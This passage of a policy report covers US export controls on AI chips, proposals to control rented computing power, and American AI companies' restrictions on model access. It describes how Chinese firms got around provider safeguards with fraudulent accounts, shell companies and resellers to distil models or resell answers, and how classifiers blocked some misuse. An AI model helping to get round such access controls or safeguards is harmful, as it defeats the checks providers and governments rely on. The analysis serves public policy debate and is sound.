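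This is a sensible fix, because a shell company can keep its chips small but would find it harder to pass a government review of its owners. It burdens honest small designers in those countries, who had relied on transistor counts because they lacked approval, and their suppliers, including the six Korean companies among the 24 approved packagers. The checks depend on government enforcement, which a member of the House of Representatives has demanded, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

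### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia had designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, to fall just below the 2023 rule's second, lower set of limits, which started at 2,400. The HBM control didn't affect the H20 either, because the chip's memory comes attached to a processor.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. The government had started to control chips for the features that make them good at inference. It told Nvidia that the requirement addressed the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell.

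The policy lasted three months, until the Trump administration promised in July 2025 to grant licences for the H20. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip, partly over alleged security flaws, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October.

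In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. The January 2026 rule put this into effect, with limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000. The H200's bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, which limits it to 69 tokens per second for a single user of the 70-billion-weight model, only a fifth more than the H20. But it does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20, so the new policy helps China much more with training and large-scale services than H20 sales did.

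The government collects its 25% through a tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. President Trump imposed the 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to foreign customers. Chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States because BIS requires testing there and still presumes denial for shipments to China from other countries.

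Few Nvidia H200 chips were shipped to China at first. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that by July more Chinese companies had US licences, but deliveries remained negligible. The Chinese government was also blocking imports.

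ByteDance and Tencent received the first Nvidia H200 chips in August. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that these were meant for Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

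Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason and did not say whether sales would resume.

### Chips in factories, robots and personal computers

Many devices run models on their own chips. Most of these chips are free of the controls on AI processors, which exempt chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming graphics card has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. The 2023 rule also created a notification requirement for a few high-end gaming chips, as STR Trade's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* notes.

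Chips below the threshold can still run useful models. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, has a TPP of about 4,100 and a memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second. It could run the 70-billion-weight model at up to four tokens per second, and an 8-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight at up to 68. Apple's M3 Ultra, a desktop chip with a bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second, could run the larger model at up to 12 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

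A government could lower the threshold to include these chips, but it would then have to supervise a much larger trade. Manufacturers ship more than 200 million personal computers a year, many through ordinary shops, and anyone can resell one. By comparison, BIS expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year from its H200 policy and 375 from the foundry checks. A lower threshold would also cover games consoles, medical scanners and driver-assistance systems. The foundry checks already do this to some extent. The Chinese carmaker Nio says its driver-assistance chip has more than 50 billion transistors, so a foundry would have to presume that it was meant for a data centre.

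China could also replace many of these chips with its own. Robots and laptops mostly use memory that is cheaper than HBM, such as LPDDR5X. The Chinese memory maker CXMT unveiled two LPDDR5X chips in September 2026, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

### Chinese output and self-reliance

Estimates of how many AI chips China makes differ widely. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year, but did not explain how BIS had arrived at the figure. Three months later the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would ship about 800,000. It based this on the silicon that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through other companies, SMIC's likely output, and the HBM that Chinese companies had bought before the ban. The estimates differ partly because Kessler was talking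 about production capacity, while SemiAnalysis included chips made from stockpiled parts, which Huawei can use only once.

SemiAnalysis expected memory to become the main limit. It forecast that CXMT would make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which need eight each. Even that now looks optimistic, because no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping processors with what it called its own HBM but had not named the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot tell how much more it can get.

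Huawei's latest plans point to the same shortage. In September it said that its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. In December it asked prospective customers to supply their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei's researchers have also designed a memory stack with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, the newest standard. The design is still a long way from mass production, but with twice the lines, each can run at half the speed for the same total bandwidth, which might suit a less advanced factory.

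Critics of the controls argue that they speed up Chinese self-reliance by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Projected market shares seem to support this argument. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, says the two companies are set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take 90% of it.

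But a share can rise without any increase in output. If China bought a million foreign chips a year and made half a million of its own, losing the foreign chips would raise the domestic share from a third to 100% but leave the country with only a third as many new chips. Prices suggest that supply is tight. Chinese manufacturers raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% in two months, largely because memory had become more expensive, according to *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), from the Russian news site CNews. Since memory prices were rising worldwide, the controls can explain only part of the increase.

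Loosening the controls did not make China dependent on American chips again. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, the Chinese government held back purchases of both. It had been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, long before the controls. The controls probably hardened this policy by showing that American supplies were unreliable. But CXMT has grown quickly in ordinary memory, which foreign companies can still sell in China, so a Chinese industry can expand without a foreign embargo.

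The controls have probably brought Chinese chip designers more customers and money. They have also denied those designers the memory and manufacturing equipment needed to make enough chips. So far the shortage seems to matter more for deployment than the added business, because it limits how many models Chinese companies can run, whoever designs the chips. That would change if a Chinese manufacturer could make high-bandwidth memory in volume.

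## Proposals to control rented computing power, 2023 to mid-2026

Chinese companies that could not buy enough advanced chips could rent them abroad. A company in Shenzhen needed a US licence to import Nvidia's best chips, but it could legally run its programs on thousands of them in a Japanese or Malaysian data centre, because BIS's advisory opinions treated renting out computing power as a service. From 2023 American officials, researchers and legislators proposed several ways to close this gap, but by mid-2026 the United States still had no general control on renting.

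### The size of the gap

Data centre operators in Southeast Asia and the Middle East built businesses by buying chips that US rules let them import and renting them to customers in countries such as China, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

In December 2025, Barron's reported that the Chinese company Tencent had secured access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cited this deal in a letter to Senate leaders. The group added that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions over human rights, had used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

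*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips. If so, renting would increase the country's access to advanced AI computing power by about 60%.

### Why a cloud might be easier to control than a chip

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to BIS, Heim and Egan (2023) argue that a complete ban on renting would be a mistake. (Infrastructure as a service is the industry's term for renting out machines.) Unlike a chip seller, a cloud company can keep checking who the customer is, count the hours of chip time, which it already does for billing, and cut the customer off at any time. The US government could therefore let most Chinese customers keep renting and tighten the rules quickly if new models turned out to be dangerous.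 A ban would take business from American cloud companies, encourage China to develop its own chips and send customers to countries with looser rules.

The power to cut a customer off works better against inference than against training. A company that loses its rented chips while serving a million users has to stop until it finds another provider, but one that has finished training a model can download the weights and run them elsewhere.

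Heim and Egan nonetheless designed their scheme around training. Cloud companies would verify the identity of any customer approaching 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They would refuse to supply more than that to companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need special licences. A training run of this size would have taken about 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million, so the checks would have affected fewer than a dozen developers. By comparison, in 2022 financial companies in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion complying with financial crime rules, partly because they have to check every customer.

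A customer could try to evade the checks by using a shell company or by splitting its work between several cloud providers. Heim and Egan suggested that providers ask who ultimately owns each large customer and use a cryptographic method to compare their customer lists, revealing only the names they have in common.

A threshold of 10^26 operations would miss nearly all inference, even if providers counted it. The 70-billion-weight model in the previous section needs about 140 billion operations per token, so it would produce some 700 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. Inference is also easier to split up, because an operator can run copies of a model in separate data centres, while training needs thousands of closely linked chips. Heim and Egan also proposed that cloud companies tell the government every six months how much computing power they had rented to each region. This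 would help more with inference, because officials could notice a sharp rise in Chinese use even if no single customer was large.

The legal basis for any such control was weak. In 2023, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examined whether BIS could use existing regulations to stop users in China from renting advanced chips. It found only one way, through BIS's power to restrict how "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States) support certain activities abroad. BIS could arguably have used this power to forbid them from providing services in China that use advanced chips.

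CSET's examples show that this would leave many gaps. A Chinese cloud company could buy controlled chips for a data centre in Virginia, because the chips would never leave the United States. BIS could stop it from renting them to customers in China only if US persons took part in the sale and knew who was using the chips. A foreign cloud company could escape the control by taking Americans off its China sales team. Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies do not count as US persons. No other country had an equivalent control.

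Cloud companies also had no duty to find out where their customers were, so a company would be liable only if BIS later discovered that it had known their location. CSET therefore advised against a control on all users in China. It planned to study controls on particular users and uses, a change to the EAR that would cover rented computing power directly, and a requirement that cloud companies identify their customers.

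### Identifying foreign customers

The government tried customer identification first. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, find out who owned each corporate customer, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreigner used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

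The department based the proposal on the president's emergency economic powers, so it did not have to argue that renting was an export. The identity checks would have applied to far more people than Heim and Egan's scheme, including a foreigner renting one small server for a website. But the checks alone would not have stopped a Chinese company from renting chips, and the reports on AI would have covered only training.

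The department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks were based on an earlier order that Trump had signed in January 2021.

In June 2026 two members of the House proposed a much weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This could help an honest provider that worries about the legal risk of disclosing what its customers do, but a provider that prefers not to know about misuse could still avoid asking.

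### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control where the chips went. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost any country, with exceptions that depended on three tiers:

- The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan. Companies based there could have bought chips for use there with few restrictions.
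- The middle tier was most of the world, from Poland and Switzerland to India and the United Arab Emirates. BIS set a quota for each country of 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, did not count towards it.
- The bottom tier was Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, where BIS would have continued to refuse nearly all licences.

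Cloud companies could have exceeded the quotas by getting their data centres authorised, which would have required them to meet security standards and report to BIS. A company based in the top tier could have applied for a "universal" authorisation to build in many countries. It would have had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top tier and put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies would also have had to keep at least half in the United States. A company based in the middle tier could have applied for a "national" authorisation for a single country, with a limit rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

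The quotas would have limited inference in middle-tier countries as much as training, since they counted chips regardless of how they were used. They would have done little to reduce the total number of chips worldwide, since the chips could have gone to top-tier countries instead.

The rule was also the first to put model weights on the Commerce Control List. It covered the weights of closed models, which developers do not publish, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Sending these weights to any country would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the top tier. BIS excluded open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one.

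This control applied to copies of the weights. It could have affected where a developer ran its model, but would not have stopped people in other countries from using the model through an API. Its threshold, like those Ansari criticises, did not count computation at inference.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, called the rule imperfect but complained that President Trump had put nothing in its place. BIS formally removed the rule in November 2026.

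### Guidance in 2025 and 2026

BIS published guidance on the day it announced that it would not enforce the rule. In one document, it warned that companies could need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if they knew the provider would use them to train AI models for a company based in China, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that BIS was relying on its existing catch-all controls. These end-use controls can apply to almost any item.

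The guidance did not restrict ordinary commercial renting. A chip seller will rarely know that a cloud customer's model is meant for military intelligence. BIS's announcement mentioned both training and inference, but the detailed document dealt with training.

The confusion over Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries arose from a change made by the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Since 2023, supplying these subsidiaries with the most powerful chips had required a licence, and the rule moved that requirement into its new worldwide licensing system.

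On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could not buy the chips without a licence. BIS added that, until further notice, genuine data centre operators could keep using and servicing chips they already had. The guidance did not cover renting, so a data centre with Singaporean owners could still buy the same chips and rent them to the same Chinese company.

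### The Remote Access Security Act

ECRA gives the government power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access as a fourth activity and let BIS require licences for it and punish violations. The Act would not itself ban any service. BIS would first have to write rules. It would have to keep Congress informed about them but would not need congressional approval.

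The new power would apply to chips subject to US jurisdiction, wherever they were. In Tencent's case, BIS could regulate Datasection's service in Japan even if no US person took part, which it could not do through a control on US persons.

An earlier version of the bill stalled in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the current one by 51 votes to 0, and the full House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, argued for the bill by saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

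The House text defines remote access very broadly. It covers a foreign person's use, through a network, of any item under US jurisdiction that is in a different place from the user, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Even negligent access counts, although the standard for criminal liability stays the same. The version in the previous Congress covered only items on the Commerce Control List, but the new one does not have that limit.

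Some supporters described the bill more narrowly. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that it covered foreigners "of concern", from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the House text contains no such limit.

The limit does appear in the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which the Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton introduced with the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The bill would cover only items on the Commerce Control List and only users outside the United States. The Secretary of Commerce would have to determine that a use "has demonstrated" a serious risk, which is harder than finding that it could pose one. The power to control such uses would expire after ten years.

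The Senate text's examples of such risks include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, carries out cyberattacks or evades human control. They also include the use of tools designed mainly for offensive cyber operations, and surveillance designed mainly to undermine human rights. A company could do either of the last two by running a model that someone else had trained, so the text could also cover some inference.

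### Machines, platforms and answers

The two texts differ most in which cloud services they cover. Suppose a Chinese company wants an AI system to search surveillance video. It could rent bare machines with AI chips, install its own software, and train or run any model it likes. It could also rent a managed platform, where it supplies the data and the model while the provider maintains the machines. Or it could pay to send images to a model the provider owns and runs.

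The US standards agency NIST calls these infrastructure, platform and software as a service. The Senate text covers only infrastructure.

| Service | What the customer controls | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare machines | All the software, including the model | Covered | Covered |
| Managed platform | Its data and its model | Covered | Not covered |
| Model answers | Only what it sends to the model | Apparently covered | Not covered |

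"Covered" means that BIS could write a rule requiring a licence, if the Secretary found a serious enough risk.

A company could easily get round the Senate's limit by training the same model on the same chips through a managed platform. IAPS therefore recommends adding platforms to the Senate text, including services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" a model. The word "operate" would cover a lot of inference. It could also blur the line between providing a platform and providing model answers, since many platforms let customers choose a ready-made model and send it prompts.

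The House text could have a much larger effect on deployment. If it covers software services, as both IAPS and Baker McKenzie read it, BIS could require a licence before a foreigner used an American model through an API. IAPS warns Congress to define any such power carefully. But it also sees a chance for Congress to state exactly what BIS may control, so that the government does not have to stretch other powers, as it did in June 2026 with two of Anthropic's models.

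### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Cloud companies would face the most work, because for nearly twenty years they have based their compliance on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* points out. Under the House text's negligence standard, a provider might be liable for failing to ask who a customer was.

American companies also risk losing customers to foreign rivals. The risk was serious under a control on US persons, which would have left many of those rivals free to serve China. The Act would reduce the risk because foreign clouds that use Nvidia chips would come under the same rules. A cloud built on Chinese chips would still not be covered, but it would have to get enough of those chips.

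Identity checks raise privacy concerns for customers everywhere, because a provider cannot tell which customers are Chinese without checking many who are not. The checks could expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a dissident who runs a website on a foreign server. Heim and Egan tried to limit the intrusion by using billing records and checking only the largest customers. The Act does not require BIS to do the same.

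The breadth of the House text raises another civil liberties problem. Ordinary email and word-processing programs on American servers are also items under US jurisdiction, so the main protection for their foreign users would be the Secretary's judgement of what counts as a serious risk. ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the usual court review, which would make that judgement hard to challenge. IAPS, which supports the Act, warns that too broad a text could give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services".

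Supporters reply that the Act "does not create new export restrictions", as Americans for Responsible Innovation put it. This is correct, but it does not address objections to the power itself. The Senate text addresses these objections better, through its limits on users and services and its ten-year expiry. It would also require a public report within a year on how to protect licence applicants' privacy and reduce their costs.

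Senator Dave McCormick argues in his office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that physical possession and remote access should face equal scrutiny when there is a risk to national security. Heim and Egan's comparison suggests that remote access is less risky, because a provider can monitor a rental and end it. But this advantage depends on someone monitoring the rental, and in 2026 no general US rule required a foreign cloud company to do so. There is therefore a strong case for giving BIS some power over rented chips. Extending that power to every kind of online software is much harder to justify, because the sponsors' examples are mostly about chips.

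Freshfields reported that the Act was still waiting for a Senate vote on 30 July 2026 and thought it had a meaningful chance of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. That month legislators moved to add three other export control measures aimed at China to the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Support for tighter controls grew in November during a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China, and Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes a possible veto-proof majority. In December Senator Jim Banks said the Senate's defence bill included measures by McCormick and Cotton, but he did not name the Remote Access Security Act (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

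BIS had already used its existing powers to issue the November rule, which the Select Committee on the CCP welcomed in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

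## AI companies restrict access to their own models, 2024 to early 2026

American AI companies began refusing customers from China and some other countries before any government order covered access to AI models. The companies set these limits in their terms of service, so a customer who evaded them broke a contract rather than an export law. The results of these limits are the best available evidence of what a government control on API access could achieve.

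### What a provider can see and refuse

A company that offers a model through an API can refuse service at several points. It can ask for identity documents before it opens an account. The IP address of each request indicates the customer's rough location, and payment details can show that supposedly separate customers are the same one. The company counts requests for billing, so it can also cap a customer's use. Classifiers, smaller AI models that check prompts and answers, let it block one kind of request and still serve the rest. It can also end a customer's access almost at once.

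Nobody has these powers over published weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can also train away the model's safeguards.

A provider cannot always tell who is using its models or for what. Anthropic also sells its Claude models through cloud platforms, and other companies resell access, so it may know only the intermediary. An IP address shows where traffic enters the network, which may be far from the user. Some business customers buy a service that keeps no record of their prompts, which protects their secrets but can also hide misuse.

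### Limits by country and by owner

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would start blocking their API traffic. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were not on its list of supported countries, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024), but OpenAI had not enforced the list strictly. The block began on 9 July. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that two Chinese competitors, Alibaba and Zhipu (now known abroad as Z.ai), posted notices encouraging developers to switch to their models.

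Google did not offer its Gemini API in mainland China either. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, said in July 2024 that eligible Chinese customers could still use them from data centres outside China. An eligible Chinese business that lost access through OpenAI could therefore buy the same models from Microsoft.

A limit based on location also does not cover a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic addressed this in September 2025 by barring any organisation controlled by companies from unsupported countries, wherever it operates. This includes organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. The rule is based on ownership, whereas the government's order in June 2026 was based on the nationality of the person using the model.

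Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives several reasons for the restrictions. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even against their managers' wishes. Subsidiaries could use Claude to build products for the Chinese military. They could also use it to improve their own models and compete with American companies, which is as much a commercial concern as a security one.

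The rule cost Anthropic some business. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss in the hundreds of millions of dollars, at a time when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $5 billion a year. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the rule as the first time an American AI company had limited sales in this way.

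An ownership rule is harder to enforce than a location rule, because a provider has to find out who owns each corporate customer. Anthropic later reported that the Chinese developer MiniMax had set up a shell company, with no obvious link to its parent, to resell access to American models.

### Copying a model through its answers

The companies worried most about distillation, training one model (the "student") on the answers of a stronger one (the "teacher"). A developer sends the teacher many prompts, throws out the bad answers and adjusts the student's weights until the student answers similarly. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts so the developer can reward the good ones. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The technique is legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

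Distillation does not always take much data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

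Distillation undermines the main advantage of controlling an API, because closing an account does not remove what the student model has already learned. The student is often smaller than the teacher model, so it needs fewer chips to run. Distillation can therefore help a country cope with a shortage of chips for inference as well as for training. It cannot reproduce everything the teacher can do, and the developer still needs computing power to train the student.

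OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said in a February 2026 memo to a House committee, quoted by The News, that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Mahmood told the same committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

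Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February, attributes more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June the company told senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gives much higher numbers:

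| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The September report also accuses MiniMax and SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

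The June figure for Alibaba covered 22 April to 5 June. If it was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, or more than two million a day. Either Alibaba sharply increased its use of Claude just as Anthropic was complaining to the Senate, or Anthropic had missed much of the earlier traffic. In either case, the restrictions do not appear to have been working well.

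These accusations come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and also campaigns for export controls. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) support the general claim in a joint advisory from September. They name six Chinese companies and call distillation the core of their strategy. However, their account of DeepSeek gets the dates wrong for two models. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not release them until August and September 2025.

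Chinese officials told the Commerce Department in July 2026 that distillation was a standard technique, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told the Global Times that the accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

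Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). That suggests its managers thought distillation worked, but also that a Chinese company could develop models without it.

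### Ordinary use by barred companies

Barred companies also used American models for everyday work. This matters more for limits on deployment than distillation, which mainly concerns how China trains its models. Anthropic found that Alibaba was using Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models. The US agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write its own software.

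In November 2026 ByteDance decided to block external tools such as Claude and OpenAI's Codex from reading certain internal code and documents, even on accounts that employees paid for themselves, according to AiSeek's *ByteDance expands restrictions on external AI tools* (2026). The rule suggests that the American restrictions had not kept its staff off these tools. Some of the use may have been permitted, since OpenAI's limits depend mainly on location and ByteDance has many employees abroad.

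Moonshot and DeepSeek went further and served some of their own customers with Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed Claude's answers to customers who believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. In these cases, Chinese companies were reselling American inference despite American restrictions. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic had cited a similar use to justify its ownership rule.

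A cap on each account would not have stopped this, because Moonshot used 5,380 accounts and the average one sent fewer than six of these requests a day, well within normal use. Providers have to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing or thousands of similar prompts.

### What the restrictions achieved

Banning accounts usually caused only a short interruption. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a platform that served life scientists in unsupported countries, some of them at military institutions, but the operator was back within days. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to other accounts. The resellers behind such accounts also serve many unrelated customers, so a provider often cannot tell at first whether it is dealing with a rival laboratory or a student.

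Limits on what a model would do held up better than limits on who could use it. A researcher in a country where Anthropic did not offer Claude used it for several weeks to plan experiments on bird flu, but Anthropic's classifiers blocked the work on its stronger models, and the researcher got mostly clerical help from two of its weakest ones. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber capabilities of Fable, then Anthropic's best generally available model, and gave up because the safeguards made the answers less useful. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

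Other Chinese developers have since done much the same. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed its work, and the company has turned to models from Google and Meta, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, partly because of such safeguards. In December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported a rush to copy Google's latest models. Google, too, has begun banning suspicious accounts (Faisal, 2026, *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*).

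Restrictions by a single company therefore mostly send determined customers to whichever competitor checks least. This is an argument for a common standard, which companies could agree among themselves or a government could impose. The US agencies recommend that AI companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly change their answers to suspected copiers. The second measure is risky for honest customers, who would get worse answers if wrongly suspected and would not know to complain.

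Stricter checks would also affect a lot of harmless work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A country-wide ban applies to all of these projects, although it is meant to stop only a few.

### What a barred user can use instead

A user who loses access to the best American model may find another American model nearly as good if only one company has restricted access. If all American companies have, the user can turn to a Chinese company's API or to an open-weight model.

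How much they lose depends on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge into an index. It introduced a new version in October 2026, with these results:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | Closed | 57 |
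| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, US | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | Promised by 4 November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | Published | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Published | 32 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro came within four points of Google's model. But *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) shows that the best models anyone could download that day scored below Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's current models.

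The best open-weight model was only 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the index. The gap grew to 12 points because the test changed. The new version draws 60% of its score from questions or answers that developers cannot see, so training on similar questions helps models less. It also gives more weight to long tasks in which a model works as an agent. Earlier comparisons may therefore have overstated how good the Chinese models were as substitutes.

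Other measures show a smaller gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Mozilla report from September put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind and found them much cheaper to use. The think tank SCSP tracks the gap on an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 tests. Its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* shows the gap falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rising to 9 that November. A later comparison scores Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158.

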